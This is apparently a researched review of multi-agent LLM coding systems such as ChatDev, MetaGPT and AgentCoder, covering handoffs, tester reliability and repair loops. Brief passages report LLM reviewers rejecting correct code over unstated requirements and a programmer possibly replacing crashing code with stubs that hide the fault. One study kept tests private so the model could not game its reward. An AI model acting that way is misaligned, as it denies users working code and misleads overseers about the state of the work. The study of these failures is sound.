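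They kept the sequences that succeeded at least 30 percent of the time and combined them with a process-mining algorithm, which reconstructs a flowchart from records of past work. They then added a text version of the flowchart to the prompt for writing new sequences. With GPT-3.5, this raised the share of programs that compiled from 30 to 67 percent for games and from 18 to 46 percent for educational software. With GPT-4, every category reached at least 78 percent, up from at most 56 percent.

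The comparison covers generated processes with and without the flowchart, but not ChatDev's ordinary fixed process, so it cannot show that a process made for the task is better. Some of the results suggest the opposite. The researchers measured how far each sequence departed from a default of 14 phases that they had written. When they increased the randomness of the model's choices, the sequences moved further from the default and succeeded less often. The flowchart that helped so much also had 14 phases, down from 20 before the filtering, so much of the gain may have come from steering the model back towards a standard process. Compiling is also a weak test, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

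ChatDev has moved from a simulated company with fixed roles to configurable teams. OpenBMB, the open-source group behind the project, released *ChatDev 2.0* on 7 January 2026 as a general platform where users define agents and connect them on a visual canvas without writing code. Its templates include data visualisation, 3D modelling, research reports and teaching videos. The old version has its own maintenance branch in the repository, and the virtual company remains as one template, `ChatDev_v1.yaml`, in the game development category.

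The change to ChatDev 2.0 was fairly gradual. Users could already alter ChatDev's roles, phases and chat chain from July 2023. In May 2025 the project's researchers proposed a central controller, trained by trial and error, that selects which agent should act next during a task. A workflow in ChatDev 2.0 can still be a fixed-role pipeline, but the user can now choose the roles and their order to suit a particular task.

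### What a handoff can lose

Whatever the process, a coder that works only from a plan depends on what the plan includes. Information theory makes this precise. Let X be the request, Y the plan and Z the code. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much the plan reduces uncertainty about the request. If the coder sees only the plan, the code can depend on the request only through the plan, and the data-processing inequality applies:

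I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ H(X)

H(X) is the total information in the request. The plan cannot hold more information about the request than the request did, and the code cannot hold more than the plan. The proof takes one line. The information that the plan and the code together give about the request can be split in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The second term is zero because, once the plan is known, the code adds no information about the request. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y). Each further handoff of this kind can preserve or lose information about the request, but cannot restore it.

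Suppose a request gives a function one of eight equally likely names, which amounts to three bits of information. If the plan omits the name and contains no other clue to it, even a very capable model in the coder role will guess it correctly one time in eight at best.

In FlowGen, the waterfall and test-driven teams failed an MBPP problem that GPT-3.5 alone passed. The problem asks for a function that checks whether a dictionary (a Python table of keys and values) is empty, and the benchmark's test calls the function by the name `my_dict`. GPT-3.5 used that name. The teams used `is_dict_empty`, which is a better name but fails the test. They also made the function reject anything that is not a dictionary, which is reasonable given the description, but the test calls it with a set.

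It is unclear whether information was lost in this case. In FlowGen's description of the roles, the developer receives the requirement and design documents but not the original problem. But Lin, Kim and Chen also report that they send the entire conversation history with each prompt, so the developer may have had the right name and changed it anyway. In a single run on MBPP, they counted five errors from undefined names for the waterfall team, five for the test-driven team and none for the Scrum team, whose members all read the problem at the meeting. The plain model made seven such errors even though it always had the problem, so these counts don't support lost information as the explanation.

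One good reply to the general argument is that mutual information measures what an ideal reader with unlimited time could work out, regardless of the effort. A large number and its prime factors hold the same information, but anyone who needs the factors would much rather be given them. A plan can likewise help a coder by doing some of the work in advance. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, a single model solved more HumanEval problems when it wrote a plan first, although the plan added no new information about the request.

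The inequality also applies only to information about the request. A product manager can add facts by searching the web, and a model can fill gaps with what people usually want. When Hong and colleagues expanded the requests for five programs from an average of 13 words to 42, MetaGPT's programs grew from 178 to 257 lines, but their average quality score rose only from 3.8 to 4.0 out of 4. The product manager could evidently guess most of what the longer request specified for a familiar game such as brick breaker, but it could not guess an arbitrary function name or a rule that exists only inside one company.

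The simplest way to avoid the bound is to give the coder the request as well as the plan. The coder then has the whole request, so the handoff itself loses no information. Some of the systems do this and others do not.

| System | What the coder receives | Original request included? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration | Request, plan and test reports | Yes, at every stage |
| MetaGPT | Requirements document and design | Yes, in a field that the product manager fills in |
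| ChatDev | Solutions of earlier phases and a fixed prompt | Not specified in the paper |
| FlowGen, waterfall and test-driven | Requirement and design documents | Not as a listed input, but possibly in the conversation history |
| FlowGen, Scrum | The same, after a meeting about the problem | Yes, at the meeting |
| AgileCoder | Sprint tasks, acceptance conditions and relevant parts of the pool | Not specified in the paper |

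MetaGPT's entry is accurate only if the product manager copies the request faithfully. In the printed example, the entry begins "The boss requires", which reads like a paraphrase. Even when the request is included, the coder may not follow it. Self-collaboration's web applications, for example, got some details wrong.

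## How the tester judges the code

The systems of 2023 judged the coder's program in three ways. In Self-collaboration and in ChatDev's code review, a language model reads the program and writes a report. ChatDev's system test runs the program and reports any crash to the programmer. AgentCoder and MetaGPT run the program against self-written tests, not the hidden tests that a benchmark uses for grading.

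### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A tester can accept a wrong program or reject a correct one, so measuring its errors takes two rates. The detection rate is the share of wrong programs it rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct programs it rejects. The detection rate alone is not enough, because a useless tester that rejected every program would have a perfect detection rate.

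| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it misses | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reads the code | In principle any kind | Errors that appear only with particular values | Invented requirements, misread code |
| The system runs the program and looks for crashes | Syntax errors, missing imports, undefined names | Wrong answers, and crashes in code that did not run | Few, mostly missing libraries or unsuitable inputs |
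| The system runs the program against self-written tests | Crashes and wrong answers on the tested inputs | Wrong answers on other inputs, and misunderstandings that the tests share | Tests with a wrong expected answer |

The line `list(set(lst))` from the Self-collaboration example runs without crashing, so a test that checks only for crashes would accept it. A test whose list contains the same number twice would show that the line wrongly removes duplicates.

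How much a rejection means also depends on the coder. If c is the share of programs that are correct before the check, f the false-alarm rate and d the detection rate, then

share of rejections that are mistaken = c·f / (c·f + (1 − c)·d)

A tester with f = 0.1 and d = 0.9 rejects 10 percent of correct programs and 90 percent of incorrect ones. If half of the coder's programs are correct, one rejection in ten is a mistake. If 90 percent are correct, half of the rejections are mistakes. The tester therefore becomes less useful as the coder improves, which matters when comparing results from 2023 with later ones.

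### Checking by reading alone

Dong and colleagues did not report either rate for their tester. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) later examined how models misjudge code. It reports that 37 percent of wrong acceptances came from bugs the model did not notice, such as a missing check that the description explicitly required, and 19 percent of wrong rejections came from misreading what a line of code does. The models were also more likely to overrate code written by language models than code written by people, which could be a problem for a team in which the same model writes and reviews the code.

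Other false alarms come from requirements that nobody stated. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen describe models that reject a correct program for being slow when the task does not mention speed, raise unfounded concerns about rounding, or wrongly report that a loop stops one step too early. They also found that models rejected many more correct programs when required to explain the problem and propose a fix, which is close to what a tester in a role-based team does.

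The problem now looks much smaller. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models. When asked for explanations and fixes, the models rejected 20.3 percent of the programs labelled correct, compared with an average of 60.7 percent in the original results. Many of the newer models' rejections were justified. The original verification code for MBPP defined its tests but never called them, so some wrong programs were labelled correct. After Farrag corrected the labels, the false-alarm rate was 5.9 percent, or 3.7 percent when the models gave only a verdict. The detection rate was about 99 percent either way.

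These reviewers can do things that the models of 2021 generally could not. For example, one traced a faulty greatest common divisor function on the inputs 35 and 21 and showed that it would call itself with the same values forever. But the programs were short and their bugs were planted. A model may find it harder to notice a mistake it has just made. False alarms also remain common in some areas. Farrag cites Mahmud's 2026 study of hardware designs, in which twelve current models rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct designs.

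### What running the program adds

In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed the code without running it and overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues therefore had the engineer agent write unit tests, run them and debug the code if any failed. This raised pass@1 by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP.

On larger programs, the change mainly reduced manual work. The average number of manual corrections per program fell from 2.25 to 0.83, while the quality score rose only from 3.67 to 3.75 out of 4. A typical correction changed at most three lines to fix a failed import or a wrong class name. Such errors usually crash the program, so running it without any tests would probably have found many of them.

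Self-collaboration gained much less when Dong and colleagues added a compiler to the team. The score on HumanEval rose from 63.5 to 64.6 percent, about two problems, but the score on HumanEval-ET fell from 51.9 to 50.0 percent. They suggest that the tester could already find some of the errors by reading the code. The tests were probably part of the reason too, because the compiler ran only the examples printed in each problem, which are few and mostly simple. The compiler team even had an advantage, since the agents in the other teams worked from the description without the examples.

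### AgentCoder's programmer, test designer and test executor

AgentCoder focuses mainly on the tests. The programmer is a language model that restates the problem, chooses a method, writes pseudocode and then writes the Python code. The test designer is a second copy of the model. Its prompt contains the function's name and inputs, the description and any examples, but not the programmer's code.

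Huang and colleagues don't show the designer the code because it could bias the tests. For example, if the program doesn't handle empty lists, the designer might forget to test them. They also suspect that a model writes worse code and worse tests when it has to do both in the same conversation.

The designer's prompt asks for three kinds of test. Basic tests use ordinary inputs. Edge tests use unusual ones, such as an empty list or a list whose elements are all the same. Large-scale tests check whether the program can handle a lot of data in a reasonable time.

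The test executor, an ordinary Python script, extracts the code and the tests from the two models' replies, joins them into one program and runs it. If every test passes, the script returns the code to the user. Otherwise, it sends the error message to the programmer for another attempt. The test results come from running the program, whereas Self-collaboration's tester can make them up. But a model wrote the expected answers, so those can still be wrong.

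This happens in the paper's example, where the task is to decide whether any two numbers in a list are closer to each other than a given threshold. One of the designer's tests uses the list [1.0, 2.5, 3.5, 5.0] with a threshold of 1.0 and expects the answer "true". The nearest two numbers are exactly 1.0 apart, not closer, so the answer should be "false". The programmer made the same mistake and wrote `<=` where the description calls for `<`, so the faulty program passes a test that a correct one would fail. The designer had not seen the code, but both roles used the same model and the same description.

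One of the large-scale tests also seems to allow too little time. It uses 100,000 numbers, and the expected result is no close pair. The program compares every pair, so it would make about five billion comparisons. That would take minutes in Python, but the script seems to allow five seconds. A correct program that compares every pair would also fail, although the task sets no speed requirement.

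### Accuracy and coverage of the tests

Huang and colleagues count a test as accurate if the benchmark's reference solution passes it. They also report line coverage, the share of lines in the reference solution that run during the tests. The table compares AgentCoder with MetaGPT and CodeCoT, an earlier method in which a single agent writes the code and the tests. All figures are percentages.

| System and model | Accuracy, HumanEval | Accuracy, MBPP | Coverage, HumanEval | Coverage, MBPP |
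|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCoder, GPT-4 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| MetaGPT, GPT-4 | 79.3 | 84.4 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
| AgentCoder, GPT-3.5 | 87.8 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 89.5 |
| CodeCoT, GPT-3.5 | 67.1 | 79.0 | 77.2 | 82.9 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 47.0 | 57.2 | 70.2 | 61.3 |

Coverage is the weaker measure because a test can run a line and still check for the wrong answer, and a line that works for one value may fail for another.

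An accuracy of 90 percent sounds high, but a program has to pass every test. Suppose that each test is right with probability 0.9 and that errors are independent. The chance that five tests are all right is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

A correct program would then fail at least one test in 41 percent of cases. With ten tests, the chance that all of them are right drops to 35 percent. Adding tests raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

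Errors in generated tests tend to cluster in the same problems. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had GPT-4o write ten tests for each HumanEval problem. It got 89.8 percent of the expected answers right, and it got every answer right for 59 percent of the problems. If the errors had been independent, that figure would have been 34 percent. Even so, 41 percent of the test suites contained at least one wrong answer, and with 20 tests per problem, 52 percent did.

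It is unclear whether AgentCoder's 89.6 percent counts single tests or whole suites. The description suggests single tests, and the figure is almost identical to GPT-4o's for single answers. But every HumanEval accuracy in the table matches a whole number of problems out of 164 (89.6 percent is 147 of them), which would be unlikely if Huang and colleagues had counted single tests. AgentCoder would wrongly reject about one correct program in ten if the figure counts whole suites, and perhaps four in ten if it counts single tests.

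### Does it help to hide the code from the test designer?

The next table gives pass@1 in percent with GPT-3.5. The second row is Huang and colleagues' single-agent control, which writes the code and then the tests in one conversation.

| System | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeCoT | 79.3 | 69.5 | 89.5 | 63.0 |
| Single agent | 71.3 | 61.6 | 79.4 | 59.1 |
| AgentCoder | 79.9 | 77.4 | 89.9 | 89.1 |

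AgentCoder solves only one more problem than CodeCoT on HumanEval, but 13 more on HumanEval-ET. We would expect this if independent tests help, because when code and tests miss the same cases, the program may pass the benchmark's few original tests but fail on the unusual inputs in the extended set. However, Huang and colleagues took CodeCoT's scores from the CodeCoT paper, so the prompts and the version of GPT-3.5 may have differed.

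Huang and colleagues' own control, a single agent that writes both the code and the tests, is a fairer comparison. AgentCoder beats it by a wider margin, 8.6 points on HumanEval and 15.8 on HumanEval-ET. The single agent's tests were also much less accurate, at 61.0 percent on HumanEval and 51.8 percent on MBPP. Huang and colleagues credit AgentCoder's more accurate tests to the separate test designer's detailed prompt, which asks for three kinds of test. They do not make clear whether the single agent had equally detailed instructions, so some of the gain may come from the prompt rather than from hiding the code from the test designer.

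AgentCoder's score on MBPP-ET, the extended version of MBPP, is hard to explain. AgentCoder drops less than one point from MBPP to MBPP-ET, while CodeCoT drops 26 and the single agent drops 20. With GPT-4, AgentCoder scores 91.8 percent on both. Huang and colleagues attribute the small drop to rigorous tests. But a test designer working only from the description has no basis for predicting the outputs that the extended tests require for inputs the description never mentions.

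Better evidence that code misleads a test writer comes from real bugs. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) collected 318 methods from open-source Java projects, each in a buggy and a corrected version, and had 11 models write tests from them. They call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the corrected one. For example, one method should treat two pieces of text as equal when they contain the same characters, even if they are stored as different types. The buggy version returned "false" when the types differed, and a model that had read it wrote a test that required "false".

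In the experiment, models that saw the buggy version wrote significantly more misguided tests and fewer that exposed the bug. An earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), counted every test that the buggy program passes as misguided. That overstates the effect because the buggy and corrected programs behave the same way for most inputs, so most of these tests pass on both.

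Zhao and colleagues then had the model describe what the method should do and gave the test writer only this description. Misguided tests became rarer and more tests found the bug. Adding the description without removing the code made no meaningful difference. This supports AgentCoder's main design choice, which is to hide the code from the test designer. AgentCoder's designer also has the original request, which is a better basis for tests than a description that a model derived from buggy code. Hiding the code still can't prevent the coder and the test designer from misreading the request in the same way, as the threshold example shows.

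### Which part of AgentCoder does the work?

Huang and colleagues also removed agents one at a time. The programmer alone scored 61.0 percent on HumanEval. Giving it the designer's tests to read, without running them, raised this to 64.0 percent. Running only the examples from the problem description gave 64.6 percent. With both the designer and the executor, the score was 79.9 percent. The gain seems to require many tests and a way to run them, which fits the small effect of the compiler in Self-collaboration.

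On MBPP, running only the examples helped far more, raising the score from 47.9 to 69.3 percent. But MBPP has only three tests per problem, and its prompts include two or three, so the programmer was probably working with some of the tests later used to grade its code.

### Self-written tests with stronger models

By 2024 the leading models solved most HumanEval problems on the first attempt, and revising code based on self-written tests began to make it worse. In an experiment by Chen, Tao and colleagues, a model wrote a program and ten tests, then revised the program if any test failed. The table shows HumanEval pass@1, in percent, after one round of revision in which the model received the details of a failed test.

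| Model | First attempt | After self-written tests | After the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 | 87.2 | 97.0 |

The models could improve their programs when given a correct test report. But on HumanEval and MBPP, most programs that failed a test the model had written were correct. In one case, GPT-4o wrote a correct function, but its test expected 1 where the description implied 4. The model followed the test and made the function wrong.

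LiveCodeBench consists of harder problems from programming contests, so more first attempts are wrong and more rejections are correct. GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0 to 49.3 percent when it was told only that its program had failed, but only to 46.4 percent when it also received the details of the failed test, some of which were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell slightly in both cases.

Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried a check that needs no expected answers. The system runs the program on a test input and records the values of its variables after each block of code. The model then uses this record to judge whether the program works correctly. After one round, GPT-4o's score rose by 1.2 points on HumanEval and 1.3 on LiveCodeBench. These gains are small, but the model no longer relies on its own earlier predictions. Results for other models were less consistent, and Llama 3 70B lost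 3.7 points on the extended version of HumanEval.

An agent working on existing software has more information to use, including the project's own tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied single agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. The agents could decide whether to write tests. Claude Opus 4.5 created test files in 83.6 percent of the tasks and solved 74.4 percent. GPT-5.2 created them in only 2.4 percent and still solved 71.8 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking created them in almost every task and solved 63.4 percent.

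Different models vary in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for the same model. When they told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so in nearly every task and solved 359 of the 500, as many as before. The 27 tasks it newly solved were offset by 27 it no longer solved. When told not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit from writing tests. For Kimi, the result is compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. All the agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code without saving it in a file, so the study does not show that they could manage without running code.

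All five models that wrote enough test files to analyse wrote more lines that print a value than lines that check one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print lines and 5 checks per task. These agents seem to use test files largely to see what a program does, and less to pass or fail it. The record of variable values in the GPT-4o experiment had a similar use.

*TDFlow* (2025) avoids the problem of unreliable tests by giving its agents the human-written tests that SWE-bench normally hides. This suits a team whose developers write tests before the code, but it leaves out the job of AgentCoder's test designer, which is to work out the right answers from a description.

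## The generate-test-fix loop: when repair helps and when it stops

When the tester rejects a program, the coder revises it and the tester checks it again. All four 2023 systems use some version of this loop.

### The loop and its stopping rules

In its general form, the loop runs as follows.

1. The coder writes a program from the request and any plan.
2. The tester checks the program and reports what it found.
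3. If the tester accepts the program, the system submits it.
4. If the system has reached its limit, it submits the latest program anyway.
5. Otherwise the coder reads the report, revises the program, and the loop returns to step 2.

The systems differ mainly in what ends the loop.

| System | Stops early when | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration | The tester's report finds no problems | Four interactions |
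| MetaGPT | The engineer's own unit tests pass | Three retries |
| ChatDev | Two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged | Ten rounds per subtask |
| AgentCoder | Every self-written test passes | A fixed budget, up to five iterations in the experiments |

Self-collaboration, MetaGPT and AgentCoder stop early when a check approves the code, so a tester that is too lenient ends the loop too soon. ChatDev stops when the conversation has stalled and the programmer is no longer changing the code. This saves money, but the code may still contain a fault that the programmer could not find.

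### A simple model of the loop

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the tester and the coder affect the result. It has four parameters:

- s, the detection rate (d in the earlier formula)
- f, the false-alarm rate
- r, the chance that a revision fixes a wrong program
- b, the chance that a revision breaks a correct program

Let x be the chance that a program that is correct now ends up correct, and y the chance that a program that is wrong now ends up correct. If the number of rounds is unlimited, then

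x = (1 − f) + f[(1 − b)x + by]

y = s[rx + (1 − r)y]

The tester accepts a correct program with probability 1 − f, and the loop ends with a correct result. If it raises a false alarm, the coder makes an unnecessary revision that breaks the program with probability b, and the loop continues. A wrong program can end up correct only if the tester rejects it, which is why s multiplies everything in the second equation.

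Suppose 60 percent of first programs are correct and that f = 0.1, b = 0.2 and r = 0.4. With a detection rate of 0.8, the equations give x ≈ 0.99 and y ≈ 0.61, so the final share of correct programs is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.61, or about 84 percent. With a detection rate of 0.4, y drops to 0.21 and the final share is about 67 percent. The next table also shows results for a limited number of revisions.

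| Revisions allowed | Correct at the end, s = 0.8 | Correct at the end, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 72% | 65% |
| 2 | 78% | 67% |
| 4 | 82% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 67% |

With the weaker tester, rounds after the second add almost nothing. A better coder would not help much either. Doubling r to 0.8 raises the final share from 67 to 73 percent, and a coder that fixed every fault on its first try would reach only 75 percent. The tester limits the loop in this example because it approves 60 percent of the wrong programs the first time it sees them, so the coder never gets a chance to repair them.

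The loop can also lower the score. With s = 0.4 and the other values as before, this happens once more than about 92 percent of first programs are correct, because the loop then breaks more correct programs than it fixes wrong ones. This matches the drop Chen and colleagues found in GPT-4o's HumanEval score when the model revised programs that had failed its own tests.

The model is too optimistic because it assumes that every check and every revision is independent of the earlier ones. AgentCoder, for example, runs the same tests on every version of a program. If a test has a wrong expected answer, a correct program will fail it each time, until the programmer breaks the code to satisfy the test or the budget runs out.

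### Scores by round

Several studies report how the score changes with the number of rounds. The most detailed, *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), ran the loop with seven newer models and no separate roles. Each model received its own program and the error message, and could make up to four revisions. The table shows HumanEval pass@1 in percent for the two GPT-3.5 teams and three of these models.

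| System | Coder alone | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration | 45.1 | 60.4 | 62.2 | – | 63.5 | – |
| AgentCoder | 61.0 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.8 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 93.3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 96.3 | – |

The jump from 45.1 to 60.4 percent in Self-collaboration reflects more than repair. Dong and colleagues ran only the coder at a limit of zero interactions, so the first step also adds the analyst's plan and the tester. Once the team is complete, going from one interaction to four adds 3.1 points, or about five problems, and 2.5 points on MBPP.

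AgentCoder's first step also adds the test designer and the executor. Its later gains are larger, totalling 5.5 points from the first iteration to the fifth, and show no sign of levelling off. Huang and colleagues report steady gains on MBPP too, from 84.1 to 89.9 percent. A limit of five iterations may therefore have stopped AgentCoder while it was still improving.

Arimbur's loop runs the benchmark's own grading tests after each attempt and stops as soon as they pass. The score therefore cannot fall, which partly explains the finding that repair helped all seven models. The experiment is still a good way to study the coder separately, because its tester is perfect (s = 1 and f = 0 in the model above). With such a tester and a constant r, every wrong program would eventually become correct.

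In practice, r fell from round to round. Across the seven models, 229 first attempts on HumanEval failed. The first revision fixed 34 percent of them, the second fixed 14 percent of the remainder, the third 12 percent and the fourth 4 percent. After four revisions, 48 percent of the original failures were still wrong. If the models had kept fixing 34 percent in each round, only 19 percent would have been left. With a perfect tester, then, the coder's ability to repair its code limits how many failures the loop can fix.

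The best number of rounds also depends on the system. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) tested existing repair tools with up to ten repairs on code generation, test writing and translation between programming languages. The tools differed in their maximum performance and in how quickly they approached it, whichever model they used, so a limit on rounds that suits one tool may be too low or too high for another.

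### Revising without a report

Dong and colleagues also tried a loop without a tester. They repeatedly told GPT-3.5 "Please improve this code" until it stopped changing the code or had revised it ten times. The final programs scored lower than the model's first ones on three of four benchmarks, falling from 57.3 to 55.5 percent on HumanEval, from 52.2 to 45.7 percent on MBPP, and from 36.8 to 32.8 percent on MBPP-ET. On HumanEval-ET, the score rose from 42.7 to 46.3 percent.

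Dong and colleagues explain that the model tended to rework how the code handled unusual inputs. This helped on HumanEval-ET, which tests many such inputs, but it also changed correct behaviour, as the tester's advice on exception handling sometimes did. The instruction implies that every program needs improving, so f and s are both 1. If the loop ran long enough, the share of correct programs would approach r/(r + b), however good the first programs were. With r = 0.4 and b = 0.2, that share is 67 percent. However, r is probably lower when nobody tells the coder what is wrong.

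### Which errors persist

Qian and colleagues tracked each error through ChatDev's system tests. From one round to the next, an error was more likely to persist than to turn into a different error. Programs that ran successfully rarely crashed in later rounds, and the total number of errors fell over time.

The most common error was "ModuleNotFound", at 46 percent, while undefined names and failed imports each made up 15 percent. Qian and colleagues take these errors as a sign that the model forgets basics such as import statements, but a forgotten import normally produces an undefined name. "ModuleNotFound" means that the program tried to import a module that Python could not find, often because the library is not installed. Rewriting the program cannot install a library, which may be one reason errors persisted.

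Repairs seem to have left some of ChatDev's programs less complete. After the code completion phase, 74 percent of the programs ran and 62.5 percent were free of placeholder code. After review and testing, 88 percent ran, but only 56 percent were free of placeholders. The programmer may sometimes have stopped a crash by replacing the faulty part with a stub, which a loop that only checks for crashes would not detect.

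Wrong answers are harder to repair than crashes. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, the models eventually fixed about 77 percent of undefined names and 66 percent of syntax errors, but only about 45 percent of cases where the program ran and returned the wrong result. The error message for an undefined name identifies the name, while a failed test often shows only that something is wrong. On one problem, Llama 4 Maverick's successive attempts produced a wrong answer, an undefined name, two more wrong answers and finally a program that timed out. Repeated revision sometimes worked, as when Llama 3.1 8B gave three wrong answers on another problem before solving it on its third revision.

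Asking the model to work out what an error means before fixing it may also help. In Arimbur's tests with Llama 3.3 70B, two rounds of repair added 12.2 points with this step, compared with 6.7 points for a plain request. These were single runs, and the first-attempt scores differed by three points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Repair or start again

Later revisions may succeed less often because the easy faults are already gone, or because the conversation keeps the model on a bad approach. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) measured the share of still-unsolved problems that each attempt solved. This share fell roughly exponentially for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a Qwen model, and the researchers set their limit at five attempts.

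Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted the same kind of curve to 18 models on HumanEval:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t, and λ is the rate at which it declines. Effectiveness drops by 80 percent after ln(5)/λ attempts. For one version of GPT-3.5, λ was 0.755, which gives 2.1 attempts. The curve fitted most models well but GPT-4 poorly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved so many problems on the first attempt (93.9 percent) that too little data remained to fit a curve.

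Adnan and Kuhn then deleted the conversation at the point where the curve indicated little further progress and gave the model only the original problem. Well-timed fresh starts led to higher accuracy than continued repair. This suggests that leftover hard problems don't fully explain why repair stops helping, because those problems are just as hard after a fresh start.

A system could also skip repair entirely, generate several programs independently, and submit one that passes the tests. Repair loops should be compared with this method because each revision takes about as much computation as a new program, or more. Repair is worthwhile if r is higher than the chance that a new program would be correct. In the illustration above, r is 0.4 and 60 percent of first programs are correct, so starting again would be better if all problems were equally hard. In practice, the problems on which the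 first program fails are usually harder than average, so an experiment is needed to find out which method works better.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing failed programs with generating new ones, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and 300 problems from APPS. For repair, the model wrote several initial programs, which were run on the benchmark's tests, and then explained and repaired each failure. In the control, the model wrote the same total number of programs, all from scratch.

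The results depended on how the researchers divided the total between first programs and repairs. When GPT-4 wrote ten first programs for each APPS problem and repaired each one once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two first programs and made ten repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. More first programs make it more likely that one is nearly right. The teams of 2023 instead write one first program and revise it repeatedly. The comparison is not exact, because Olausson and colleagues made several separate repairs of the same program, while the teams revise the latest version each time.

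Gains from self-repair varied by model and difficulty. GPT-3.5 barely benefited on APPS overall, but at the best settings it did 34 percent better with self-repair than with fresh sampling on the competition problems. The researchers suspected that the explanations were the weak point, so they had a stronger model write them. With those explanations, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 did better at every budget than they had with self-repair or fresh sampling.

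They also recruited 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. The share of GPT-4's repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3 percent with its own explanations to 52.6 percent with the human ones, and from 3.7 to 14.7 percent on competition problems. GPT-4's explanations were clearly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human ones. The tests had correctly identified the faulty programs, so a tester can also limit the loop by giving the coder a bad explanation of a real failure.

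### What newer models changed

For small models, starting again still seems better than repair. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared four ways to retry a failed problem with Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One was a blind retry, which repeated only the original request. The other three also included the failed attempt, in some cases with information about the error. The blind retry beat self-repair. It would not have helped in Self-collaboration, however, because that system chose tokens without randomness, so the model would have returned exactly the same program.

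Larger models do better with repair. Arimbur compared up to five attempts in the repair loop with five independent programs on HumanEval.

| Model | Repair, percent solved | Fresh programs, percent solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 92.7 |

The differences are at most six problems. The fresh programs were also generated with random token choice and the repairs without it, so the columns differ in more than error reports. Arimbur also reports that repair used 11 to 54 percent fewer tokens. But the count for fresh programs appears to include all five programs for every problem, even when the first one passed, while the repair loop stopped at its first success. A system that generates fresh programs could also stop at its first success, which might remove the difference in tokens.

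Stronger evidence comes from models trained to repair their code. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 models on difficult programming contest problems using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces rewarded outputs more often. The model had up to three attempts at each problem. After a failed attempt, it saw the results of the public tests, which are part of the problem statement. The reward was 1 if the final program passed all the tests, including private ones, and −1 if it failed any. Keeping some tests private prevented the model from earning the reward by copying expected answers from the error messages.

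The next table gives the percentage of test problems solved with a budget of three programs.

| Model | Three independent programs | Up to three programs with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 |

Before training, feedback made little difference. The models often returned the same program even when the feedback pointed out an error, which would trigger ChatDev's stopping rule. After training, the 70B model scored almost ten points higher with feedback than without. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the advantage was only about two points, so much of the benefit may be specific to contest problems.

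To test whether the trained models used the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with test results from a wrong solution to an unrelated problem. The models then repaired far fewer errors. But their chance of finding at least one correct program in ten conversations fell only slightly, so part of the gain came from trying more varied programs. With the total number of programs held fixed, conversations of five turns gave the best results, and ten turns brought no further benefit.

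One side experiment used two 8B models, one trained to write programs and the other to repair them. Together they solved 12.6 percent of the test problems, while a single model trained on whole conversations solved 16.0 percent. This is only one result with a small model, but it suggests that writing and repairing code do not need separate specialists.

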